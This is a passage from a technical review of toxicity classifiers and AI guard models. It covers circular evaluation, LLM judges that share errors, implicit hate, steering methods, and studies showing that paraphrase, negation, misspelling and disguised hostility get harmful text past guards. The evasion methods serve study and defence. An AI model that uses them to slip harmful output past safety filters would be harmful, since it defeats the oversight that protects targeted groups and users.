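A biased classifier might reject every text that mentions an actress. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the filtered system could then be up to 100 million times less likely to produce such a text. But for a 500-token document, the loss would rise by at most 18.4 / 500 = 0.037 per token, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. The increase is small because the penalty applies once per document and is averaged over all the tokens.

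The researchers calculated upper limits on the loss added by always choosing the best of four outputs. The limits were similar for all six groups of texts they compared, ranging from 0.09 to 0.13, but they warn that a small gap in loss is not evidence of low bias. Counting how often the filter rejects text about each group would be a more direct check.

### Grading a filter with a similar classifier

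Welbl and colleagues used one classifier to filter outputs and another to grade them, but both were trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. When they filtered the training data, they used Perspective API both to choose the documents and to grade the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity as common in the field. Perspective API supplied training labels, filtered training data and graded the models built from both, so none of these stages could reveal its errors.

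A filter looks better than it is when the classifier used to grade it misses the same harmful text. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that the filter and the grader can both detect 450 of them but neither can detect the other 50. The filter lets through 2% of the detectable ones, or 9, and all 50 of the others, and harmless text replaces whatever it rejects. Measured by the grader, harmful outputs fall from 450 to 9, a 50-fold improvement. They actually fall from 500 to 59, an improvement of about 8.5-fold. A stricter threshold can raise the measured improvement much further while the same 50 harmful outputs still get through.

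Scoring the results with another classifier helps only if that classifier makes different errors. *UniDetox* (2025) reports scores from both Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and Perspective API. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) keeps the two measures over 25 continuations but scores the continuations with Detoxify. But Detoxify was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from them.

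Many researchers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead, which can be an improvement for toxicity. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings of detoxified text in nine languages. Scores from a dedicated toxicity classifier correlated poorly with the human ratings in every language except Chinese, while GPT-4.1-mini's correlated well in all nine. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes Perspective API's accuracy on the paper's human-labelled data as random, and reports that most language models performed only slightly worse than classifiers trained for the task. Finer distinctions are harder for language models to judge. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), judges based on GPT-4o matched people's overall preference between two ways of rewriting toxic text, but did not reproduce how that preference varied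 within the human study.

Language models also share errors with each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge other models' answers to exam-style questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama got 51%. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

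The evidence is mixed on whether using a judge from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Adding judges won't solve the problem if they all miss the same errors, because a panel cannot by itself rank errors that all its members endorse, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

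High agreement between judges can mean little when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges of 356 English exchanges and their translations into five languages. On exchanges about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time. Its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 because the verdicts were almost guaranteed to match by chance. On violence and other overt harms, four of the six judges had an alpha of 0.75 or more. The outputs of a well-filtered system are similarly lopsided, so 99% agreement between the filter and the grader would be weak evidence that either catches the remaining harm.

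*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, on responses to harmful requests, many of them produced by attacks on the models' safety training. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance when measured against human labels. The test was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so at least one classifier had already misjudged every harmless response in the set. As in DeepMind's study, the responses that passed the first judge were not labelled, so we don't know how many of them were harmful.

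Once Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to rerun the DeepMind evaluation with its original scoring tool. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Retraining had also changed the API's scores over time. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it relabelled thousands of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts and changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark. They have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, but only as a fixed record for comparison with past work. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside such labels.

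Human raters have to label many outputs to measure rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 displayed outputs is harmful, they would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none harmful.

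## Implicit hate: harmful text without toxic words

The beer review in the DeepMind study was harmless but scored high for toxicity. The opposite error, missing harmful text, often occurs when the harm is implied. For example, a remark can praise an ethnic group's talent for sport in a way that suggests its members are good for little else. Every word is ordinary and some are complimentary, but readers recognize the insult because they know the stereotype. Irony is similar because the words express approval and the reader has to notice that the writer means the opposite.

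*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models used as moderators, includes a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. The models Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms in the same test, did not.

### Why classifiers learn surface cues

A classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled, and it learns to use any feature that predicts the label. Slurs and swear words predict it well, partly because many researchers collect comments by searching social media for offensive keywords. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 30% of the posts in one widely used collection of tweets are free of profanity. A classifier trained on such posts rarely needs to infer what a politely worded sentence implies.

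Classifiers also learn to treat the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a dataset in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic posts. A classifier can score well on that dataset by treating such mentions as a warning sign. But a veiled insult and a history lesson can both mention the group, so the classifier flags harmless text and still has no good way to recognise the insult.

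*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, directly tested whether the tool relies on slurs. In 110 offensive posts that contained no slurs and that the tool had missed, the audit replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group, leaving the claim about the group unchanged. From the tool's responses to the edited posts, the researchers concluded that it relies on slurs to identify hate and handles context poorly.

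False alarms also show that classifiers rely on toxic words. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were profane or aggressive but didn't target any protected group.

### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues created ToxiGen, a training dataset for detectors, to break both associations. It has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each of 13 groups, so a group's name no longer predicts the label. By the researchers' count, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote all 274,186 statements by imitating example sentences, and each statement has the same label as the examples it imitates.

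These labels are only approximate. The researchers had three raters score the harm of each of 792 statements from 1 to 5, and counted combined scores above 3 as toxic. By that measure, 30% of the statements were toxic. They then collected ratings for another 8,960 statements from the training data. Of those that GPT-3 had written in the ordinary way from toxic examples, the raters found only 58% toxic. A detector that agreed perfectly with the raters would therefore seem to miss 42% of these statements when tested against the original labels. A miss rate measured on ToxiGen means little unless it is based on the human ratings.

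The researchers tested two existing classifiers, HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa, before and after further training on ToxiGen. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The first row below uses the human-checked part of ToxiGen, and the other three use datasets written wholly or largely by people.

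| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Before the extra training, both classifiers were close to guessing on most of these datasets. HateBERT's result on ToxiGen is misleadingly low because the researchers had used HateBERT itself to make some of the statements hard to classify. Its AUC was 0.44 on those statements and 0.72 on the rest.

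Training on ToxiGen made the classifiers nearly perfect on ToxiGen itself, but it helped much less on the other datasets. Even after this training, HateBERT ranks a harmless text above a hateful one about a third of the time on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Much of what the classifiers learned seems specific to how GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's statements.

The hard statements came from a further experiment, in which a toxicity classifier influenced GPT-3's choice of words. This produced harmful text that the classifier did not flag, but it sometimes made the text harmless instead. For 62 toxic prompts, raters judged 40% of the statements generated with the classifier to be toxic, compared with 68% of those generated without it.

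If the classifier detects the insult itself, the score falls only when the insult is removed, which makes the text harmless. But a classifier that responds only to wording can also give a lower score to text that has been reworded and still contains the insult. A lower score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the insult is gone.

In the larger set of ratings, where the two methods did not share the same prompts, the difference was reversed, with raters judging 67% of the statements written under the classifier's influence toxic, compared with 58% of those written without it. HateBERT missed 59% of the toxic statements in the first group and 27% in the second. Regeneration has a weaker form of this effect because it can only choose among drafts that the generator would have written anyway.

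### Steering each token with DExperts

DExperts, a method from 2021, tries to prevent toxic text while the generator is writing. It runs three language models side by side: the generator, an "expert" trained further on non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" trained further on toxic ones. For each possible next token, it multiplies the generator's probability by a correction:

P(token) ∝ P_generator × (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α.

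The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 1.5, a word to which the anti-expert assigns ten times the expert's probability is multiplied by 0.1^1.5, or about 0.03. If both assign a word the same probability, only the rescaling changes its weight.

This works well on slurs, because the two models assign them very different probabilities. The difference is much smaller for the words of a stereotype made of common words. Both models' predictions depend on the sentence so far, so the anti-expert could in principle assign a high probability to a demeaning ending, which would steer the generator away from it. But it would have to learn this from its training comments, which are mainly openly abusive.

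*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested DExperts on explicit and implicit toxicity. The generator was GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and Perspective API scored its output. On part of RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of continuations scored 0.5 or more without DExperts, and none did with it. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5% of continuations scored 0.5 or more with DExperts.

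Surana and colleagues read the rise from 0% to 1.5% as a weakness against implicit hate. Among the failures, they found stereotypes presented as facts, coded language and backhanded compliments. They suggest that the anti-expert was trained on too little of this kind of text, which is plausible.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Surana and colleagues did not run the unsteered model on the ToxiGen prompts, so we don't know how much toxicity DExperts prevented there. A bigger problem is that they graded the continuations with Perspective API, which they acknowledge may struggle with implicit hate, so the true share of hateful continuations could be much higher than 1.5%. They say they would ideally have added other classifiers and human raters.

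The perfect result on RealToxicityPrompts also needs some caution, because the method and the grader probably miss some of the same harmful text. The expert and anti-expert were trained on comments that Jigsaw had released, and Jigsaw's own service graded the output. The steered runs also penalized repeated words, while the unsteered runs did not, but this is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

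In this test, DExperts took about 2.0 seconds to generate a continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds without steering. Running three models of the same size should take roughly three times as long as running one, so part of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the researchers' implementation.

On the ToxiGen prompts, the average time rose from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds. The higher token limit is a simpler explanation for this than the one Surana and colleagues give, which is that the method was working harder on difficult prompts and still failing. They allowed 30 tokens per continuation in this phase instead of 20, and DExperts does the same calculation for every token whatever the prompt says, so 50% more tokens would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

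A grader trained on implicit toxicity better shows what steering can do. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a classifier trained on ToxiGen to score continuations from Pythia-1B, a small open model. RAD, one of the methods it compared, adjusts the probability of each token according to a reward model. It lowered the probability of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.56 to 0.28. So token-level steering can reduce implicit toxicity considerably, at least as this classifier measures it, but much remains.

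Steering the generator's internal representations has similar limits. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the components of a model most responsible for toxic text and shifted their activity. On sentences derived from ToxiGen, this lowered LLaMA-3-8B's average toxicity score from 0.25 to 0.18. Two people also rated 60 outputs, a third of them from a dataset of mostly explicit toxicity, without knowing which method had produced each one. In their ratings, toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of about three outputs in 60.

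Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score further but damaged the text. On that explicit dataset, the strongest setting cut LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.01, but it also cut an automatic fluency rating from 1.47 to 0.45 on a three-point scale from 0 to 2.

### How well current guard models detect implicit hate

Guard models should do better than the older classifiers because they have a better grasp of language. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *SoftHateBench*. They used language models to rewrite 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets as calm arguments that appeal to safety, tradition or other shared values but reach the same hostile conclusion. One set of rewrites names the targeted group, a second refers to it indirectly, and a third also disguises the hostility. The table shows their results converted to miss rates, counting every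 item as hateful.

| Model | Original posts | Calm argument | Group unnamed | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18% | 39% | 63% | 89% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 29% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 42% | 72% | 29% | 58% |
| Average of the three guards | 30% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Average of three older classifiers | 43% | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| GPT5-mini | 8% | 30% | 51% | 50% |
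| Gemma3-4B | 3% | 27% | 43% | 58% |

The guards did better than the older classifiers on every set, but they still missed 65% of the calm arguments on average. This is close to the 60% miss rate assumed for implicit text in the earlier regeneration calculation.

The last two rows show general-purpose language models that Su and colleagues instructed to act as moderators. Both missed fewer of the calm arguments than any of the guards. Gemma3-4B is about the same size as Qwen3Guard-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Gemma3-4B may flag more text of every kind. The main test contained no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have had a miss rate of zero. An operator would need to know either model's false-alarm rate before replacing a guard with it.

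Unexpectedly, Qwen3Guard missed more of the original posts than of the versions that leave the group unnamed. Su and colleagues suggest that it's especially sensitive to coded references. Its results also depend on whether a tester counts its "controversial" label as a detection.

The table may make the guards look worse than they are, for two reasons. Every rewritten item had to pass an automatic safety filter before it entered the collection, so the collection favours text that filters miss. Some items may also not be hateful. Three trained annotators checked 500 items from each rewritten set, and the majority could infer a hostile position in 85% of the calm arguments but only 64% of the most disguised texts.

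The guards' miss rates remain high after correcting for the second problem. On average, the guards detected 35% of the calm arguments, while people recognised 85% as hostile. Even if everything the guards detected was among that 85%, they caught only 35 out of 85, or 41%, and missed 59%. The same calculation for the most disguised texts gives a miss rate of at least 72%.

*HatePrototypes* (2025) tested guards on hateful posts that had not been rewritten in this way. One of its datasets was the Implicit Hate Corpus, also called Latent Hatred. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes this corpus as 22,056 tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups, 6,346 of them implicitly hateful. *HatePrototypes* measured the guards by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. BLOOMz-Guard-3B scored 49 out of 100 on this corpus, and LLaMA-Guard-1B scored 52 on another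 dataset, Social Bias Frames. Random guessing would score about 50 on a dataset with equal numbers of each class.

The researchers then ignored the guards' verdicts and compared the guards' internal representation of each text with typical representations of hateful and harmless examples, which raised the scores to 61 and 70. These representations evidently contained some information about implicit hate that the verdicts did not reflect, perhaps because the guards' training had concentrated on other kinds of harm.

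Su and colleagues found something similar when they added the unstated premise of each argument to the text. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, detected 23% of the most disguised hateful texts without the premise and 92% with it. The researchers conclude that such models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. The test supports this only in part, because the added premise often states the hostile claim outright, which to some extent turns implicit hate into explicit hate.

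Broader tests had similar results. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found guard models insufficient for detecting social bias without further work, and *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models used as moderators had a limited ability to detect nuanced hate and implicit bias. Safety training seems to help a little. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared general-purpose models on a mixture of implicit and explicit hate. Models with more safety training were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for those with little.

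The gap has narrowed since ToxiGen appeared, but it is still wide. The guards in the two most detailed tests have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Small guards still matter in practice because a system that regenerates text has to run its classifier on every draft, and a small classifier takes less compute.

### When raters disagree

Any miss rate for implicit hate depends on judgments about which texts are hateful, and people often disagree about that. When raters labelled the 792 human-checked ToxiGen statements as toxic, harmless or ambiguous, all three agreed on only 55% of them, and at least two agreed on 93%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, higher than the 0.49 for the unfiltered model in the DeepMind study, but it still reflects considerable disagreement.

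The rule for combining ratings can change the miss rate more than a better classifier would. For example, three raters might read a large batch of outputs. All three call 10 texts hateful, two call another 10 hateful, and only one calls a further 20 hateful. A filter catches all of the first 10, 5 of the second 10 and 4 of the last 20.

| A text counts as hateful if | Hateful texts | Caught | Miss rate |
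|---|---|---|---|
| all three raters say so | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| at least two say so | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| at least one says so | 40 | 19 | 52.5% |

The filter's measured miss rate depends on how the raters' labels are combined, even though the filter's verdicts stay the same. The usual method is a majority vote, which can undercount implicit hate. Recognising a coded insult takes background knowledge, and if only one rater in three has it, the vote leaves the text out of the count of harmful outputs. The filter's miss rate then looks better because most of the raters missed the same insult as the filter.

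Sometimes none of the raters knows enough to recognise that a text is harmful. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe a statement that warmly thanks MGTOW, an online men's movement that they call misogynistic. The raters marked the statement as harmless, probably because they didn't recognise the name. If a filter had flagged it, that would have been counted as a false alarm.

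## Paraphrase: how often rewording changes a guard model's verdict

A guard model should at least give the same verdict on two texts that mean the same thing, even if people disagree about whether those texts are hateful. Researchers can check this without deciding which verdict is right. Pinneri and Louizos tested this on six open guard models: a larger and a smaller version of each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

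The researchers took prompts from ToxiGen and had Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, write the responses. The same model rephrased each response several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone, and then judged whether each version still meant the same. They dropped versions that failed this check. Each guard then scored the original responses and the remaining paraphrases, with a threshold of 0.5.

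The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. The table groups the responses by the guard's score for the original, converted so that a higher score means more harmful.

| Guard model | Confidently harmful (0.75 or more) | Uncertain | Confidently harmless (0.25 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
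| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Only a flip from harmful to harmless can help a text evade the filter, so the column for confidently harmful responses matters most. A flip the other way blocks a text that would have passed in its original wording, which is a mistake only if the text is harmless.

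Even a flip from harmful to harmless isn't always an evasion. The groups are based on the guards' own verdicts, and nobody labelled the responses, so some of these flips may correct a false alarm. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels, the guards classified between 48% and 81% of responses correctly, so many of their verdicts on the ToxiGen responses could be wrong too.

The large gap between the two confident groups has several plausible causes. If a high score depends on one or two words, a paraphrase that replaces them can lower the score, while a harmless sentence rarely gains such a word by chance. Many harmless responses also score far below the threshold. Finally, a language model asked to rephrase an offensive statement may tone it down regardless of its instructions.

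### How strong the evidence is

Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses each group contains, but their percentages suggest that the guards flagged few. When they split the responses at 0.5, with no uncertain group, the verdict changed in at least one paraphrase for between 59% and 80% of the flagged responses. Llama Guard 3 8B's rate of 59.09% matches 13 out of 22, and ShieldGemma 9B's 59.38% matches 19 out of 32. All six rates match a fraction with a denominator below 60, whereas a random percentage would do so only about one time in nine. The true counts are still uncertain because multiples such as 26 out of 44 fit equally well. If Llama Guard 3 8B did flag only 22 responses, the 95% interval for its flip rate is about 39% to 77%, which is too wide to rank the guards.

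The label flip rate also rises with the number of paraphrases per response, another figure the paper doesn't give. If every paraphrase had the same independent chance of flipping the verdict, a label flip rate of 50% would mean a 13% chance per paraphrase with five paraphrases, 6.7% with ten and 3.4% with twenty. In practice the flips are not independent, since the verdict flips easily for some responses and hardly at all for others. Still, the chance that a single rewording gets a flagged response through is probably well below the rates in the table.

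The check on meaning is another weak point, because Qwen was judging its own paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's judgment on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They counted a pair as equivalent if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5, and only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted were equivalent. When they counted only Qwen's most confident acceptances, that share rose to 92%, but those acceptances included less than 7% of all the equivalent pairs.

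The 64% probably understates how well the check works on paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. Qwen accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. If 80% of its paraphrases keep the meaning and it accepts good and bad ones at the same rates, about 96% of those it accepts keep the meaning. But a single bad paraphrase can flip a whole set, and with ten accepted paraphrases per response, about 36% of the sets would contain at least one that changes the meaning.

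Some of the published examples, from a later test with unusual styles, change the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a harm score of 0.79 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.10. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a lower score is reasonable. In another example, a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept apart from society scored 0.74, while a version that presented this as partly for their own protection scored 0.13. The second version makes the same demand in a gentler tone, and some readers would judge it less harshly.

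Two sets of human-written paraphrases avoid this problem. One contains ways to decline a request, and the other ways to agree with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average harm score of only 0.04 across prompts, but on at least one prompt the score differed by 0.98 from that of a standard refusal, so the guard is sensitive to wording. However, the refusals are harmless, and the researchers considered the agreements only in cases where the guard had passed the original. These two sets therefore show that rewording can make the guard flag a text, while the evidence that rewording can get harmful text past it comes from Qwen's paraphrases.

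### Ordinary rewording and deliberate search

The label flip rate overstates the risk from a generator happening to word a harmful answer differently, because that answer gets one chance to pass the filter, while the rate counts a flip if any paraphrase in a set succeeds. It probably understates what a determined person could achieve, because Qwen wrote its paraphrases without seeing the guards' scores, while a person can keep rewording an answer and learn from each verdict. Pinneri and Louizos say that they studied natural variation, not attacks.

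When a filter rejects a model's answer to a hard prompt and the model tries again, the new answer may say much the same harmful thing in different words. Repeated retries can therefore work much like a search for wording that the filter accepts, even though nobody is trying to defeat it.

A study with better controls found much smaller effects, though it reworded a different text. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English, including a paraphrase written by a person and a version with typing errors, and left everything else, including the action, unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the request's spacing. For every general-purpose guard, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than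 the placebo did. For the four guards built specifically to judge agents, the average increase over the placebo ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points.

These figures are lower partly because Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted every reworded case separately, instead of checking whether any version in a set flipped the verdict. They also kept the action being judged the same, whereas Pinneri and Louizos reworded the judged text itself. The placebo would still have been useful in Pinneri and Louizos's experiment. If an extra space flips some verdicts near the threshold, those flips aren't evidence that the guard misunderstands paraphrases, even though they let the same text through.

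The agent study also found that flips can be concentrated in a few requests, so an average flip rate is a poor guide to how a guard treats those requests. When the researchers translated the requests into other languages, a few long requests accounted for most of the extra flips. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of steps blocked by a guard called TS-Guard from 12% to 92%.

### Training a guard to be consistent

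Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all versions of a response the same score. The guard first scores every paraphrase in a set. The training procedure combines these scores into a shared target, then adjusts a small number of added weights to bring each score closer to it. The quantity to minimise is the average distance from the target,

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − t|,

where pᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase i and t is the target. The method needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores.

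Training the guards towards the average score across paraphrases made them more lenient. Suppose five versions of a harmful response score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10. Their average is 0.63, so training pulls the three confident verdicts down towards the threshold. If the scores are 0.90, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the average is 0.32, and the guard learns to pass the only version it had caught. In the experiment, averaging left some guards with no texts in the confidently harmful group. It sharply cut the label flip rate, which would be zero for a guard that passed everything, but accuracy on BeaverTails fell.

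The researchers' preferred target depends on which way the harm scores are skewed. To determine this, they convert the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and compare the quartiles. If a minority of versions score much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile of the harm scores, so the guard follows the stricter majority. In the first example above, this gives a target of 0.92. If a minority score much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, so the guard follows the more lenient majority. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 60th percentile, which is slightly strict.

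This rule can still reinforce a guard's mistakes. If a guard misses most versions of a veiled insult but catches one, the target is low, and training lowers the score of the version it caught. Despite this risk, accuracy on BeaverTails rose by between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points for five of the guards and fell by only 0.1 points for the smaller Granite Guardian.

Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced the label flip rate by about 58%. That figure is a simple average of the rates in three confidence groups, so it can improve when responses move between groups, even if no verdict changes. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, can move responses this way. It divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.61, which moves the response from the confidently harmful group to the uncertain group but keeps the verdict the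 same, because the score is still above 0.5. Scaling alone cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the uncertain group from 50% to 3%, because it filled the group with responses whose verdicts were stable.

Splitting the responses at the threshold avoids this problem.

| Guard model | Flagged responses that flip, before training | After | Passed responses that flip, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
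| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% | 37% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% | 47% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 36% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% | 34% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

The flip rate among flagged responses fell from 68% to 45% on average, but the rate among passed responses rose for five of the six guards.

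The before and after figures also cover different responses, because training changes which ones a guard flags. For the smaller Llama Guard, the simplest fractions that match the exact percentages are 31 out of 39 before training and 32 out of 87 after. If those are the real counts, the number of flagged responses that could pass the guard in some wording barely changed, and the rate improved because the guard flagged more responses. The number that stayed flagged in every wording would have risen from 8 to 55. That would help an operator if the newly flagged responses are harmful, but the experiment has no labels to confirm that they are.

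The researchers tested the guards on four styles absent from training (Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk) to see whether the guards had only learned Qwen's usual way of paraphrasing. After training, the share of confidently harmful responses whose verdict flipped in at least one version fell for every guard, from 85% to 27% for the smaller Llama Guard but only from 20% to 17% for the larger Granite Guardian. Across the six guards, the share after training was still between 17% and 37%.

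For confidently harmless responses, the flip rate rose from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian and also rose for both versions of Llama Guard, but it fell for the other three models. These increases mean more text is blocked, which doesn't make evasion easier but would cause extra retries and refusals in a system that regenerates blocked text. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that paraphrases written by people would be a stronger test than another set of styles.

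### Negation

Unlike a paraphrase, inserting "not" before an insult changes the meaning. The classifier's verdict should change too, but it often stays the same.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, collected 24 comments to which Perspective API had given high toxicity scores and negated the offensive words. Most of the scores stayed above 0.5. A comment saying that a candidate's voters were not idiots scored 0.86, almost as high as the version that called them idiots. When the researchers deleted the negated words before scoring, that comment's score fell to 0.25, and most of the others also fell below 0.5. The deletion step roughly doubled the processing time.

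These errors are false alarms, so they don't help an insult get through, but disguised spelling can. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano generated 1,000 misspelled variants of each comment, and with heavy misspelling the average score fell to around 0.5 or lower for 22 of the 24 comments. Restoring the normal spelling before scoring brought most scores back close to their original values.

A classifier that ignores "not" could also miss harmful text. A sentence saying that a group does not deserve equal rights may contain no offensive words, and it is harmful only because of the "not". Neither this study nor its successor tested such sentences.

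The successor study, *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026), inserted "not" before the toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's data. Perspective API scored only 0.3% of the altered comments as non-toxic. The experiment may date from around 2022, when the researchers last accessed some of their web sources.

Their most successful remedies leave the classifier unchanged and recalculate its score. The software splits a comment into negated and non-negated segments, and the classifier scores each one. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the software replaces its score s with 1 − s. It then combines the scores, giving more weight to longer segments in one version and estimating Perspective API's own weights in another. These two versions cleared between 82% and 87% of the negated comments.

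That success rate says nothing about misses, because the test counted every cleared comment as correct. A program that cleared everything would have scored 100%. Some comments also contained other abuse that the researchers had not negated, so clearing them may have been a mistake. Weighting by length adds a further risk. If a five-word insult scores 0.95 and a harmless fifteen-word negated clause next to it scores 0.05, the combined score is

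0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.275,

and the insult passes.

### Averaging over paraphrases when scoring

Alexiou and Mertoguno also tried replacing each negated word with antonyms, then generating paraphrases and averaging their scores. In the one example they report in detail, the score fell from 0.80 to about 0.25. Averaging can correct a verdict that depends on an unusual wording, because the scores of the other versions offset it.

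The number of texts to score grows quickly with the number of negated words. With up to five replacements per negated word and ten paraphrases of each resulting sentence, a comment with three negated words produces up to 5³ × 10 = 1,250 texts. The researchers waited one second between queries, so scoring that many takes about 21 minutes. They therefore dropped the paraphrasing from their larger test. Replacing the words alone got only 37–42% of the comments past the filter, partly because many swear words have no opposite.

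Averaging scores across paraphrases has the same weakness at this stage as in training. If a guard recognises the harm in only one of five wordings, the other four scores outweigh the correct one. Blocking a text whenever any paraphrase scores high would catch it, but would also cause many more false alarms, and a system that regenerates blocked text would have to do the extra scoring on every draft.

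Paraphrases can also help to set a classifier's threshold. Punjabi tested this on user prompts in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*. At their default thresholds, five widely used classifiers rejected 5% to 92% of the paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. Punjabi then used paraphrases to give each prompt its own threshold. This method guarantees a limit on false alarms if a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are statistically interchangeable. False alarms fell to 11–23%, but the share of harmful prompts that the classifiers caught on a standard benchmark also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%, and four of the five caught no more than 14%.

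## Redwood Research's injury filter: strict thresholds and human adversaries

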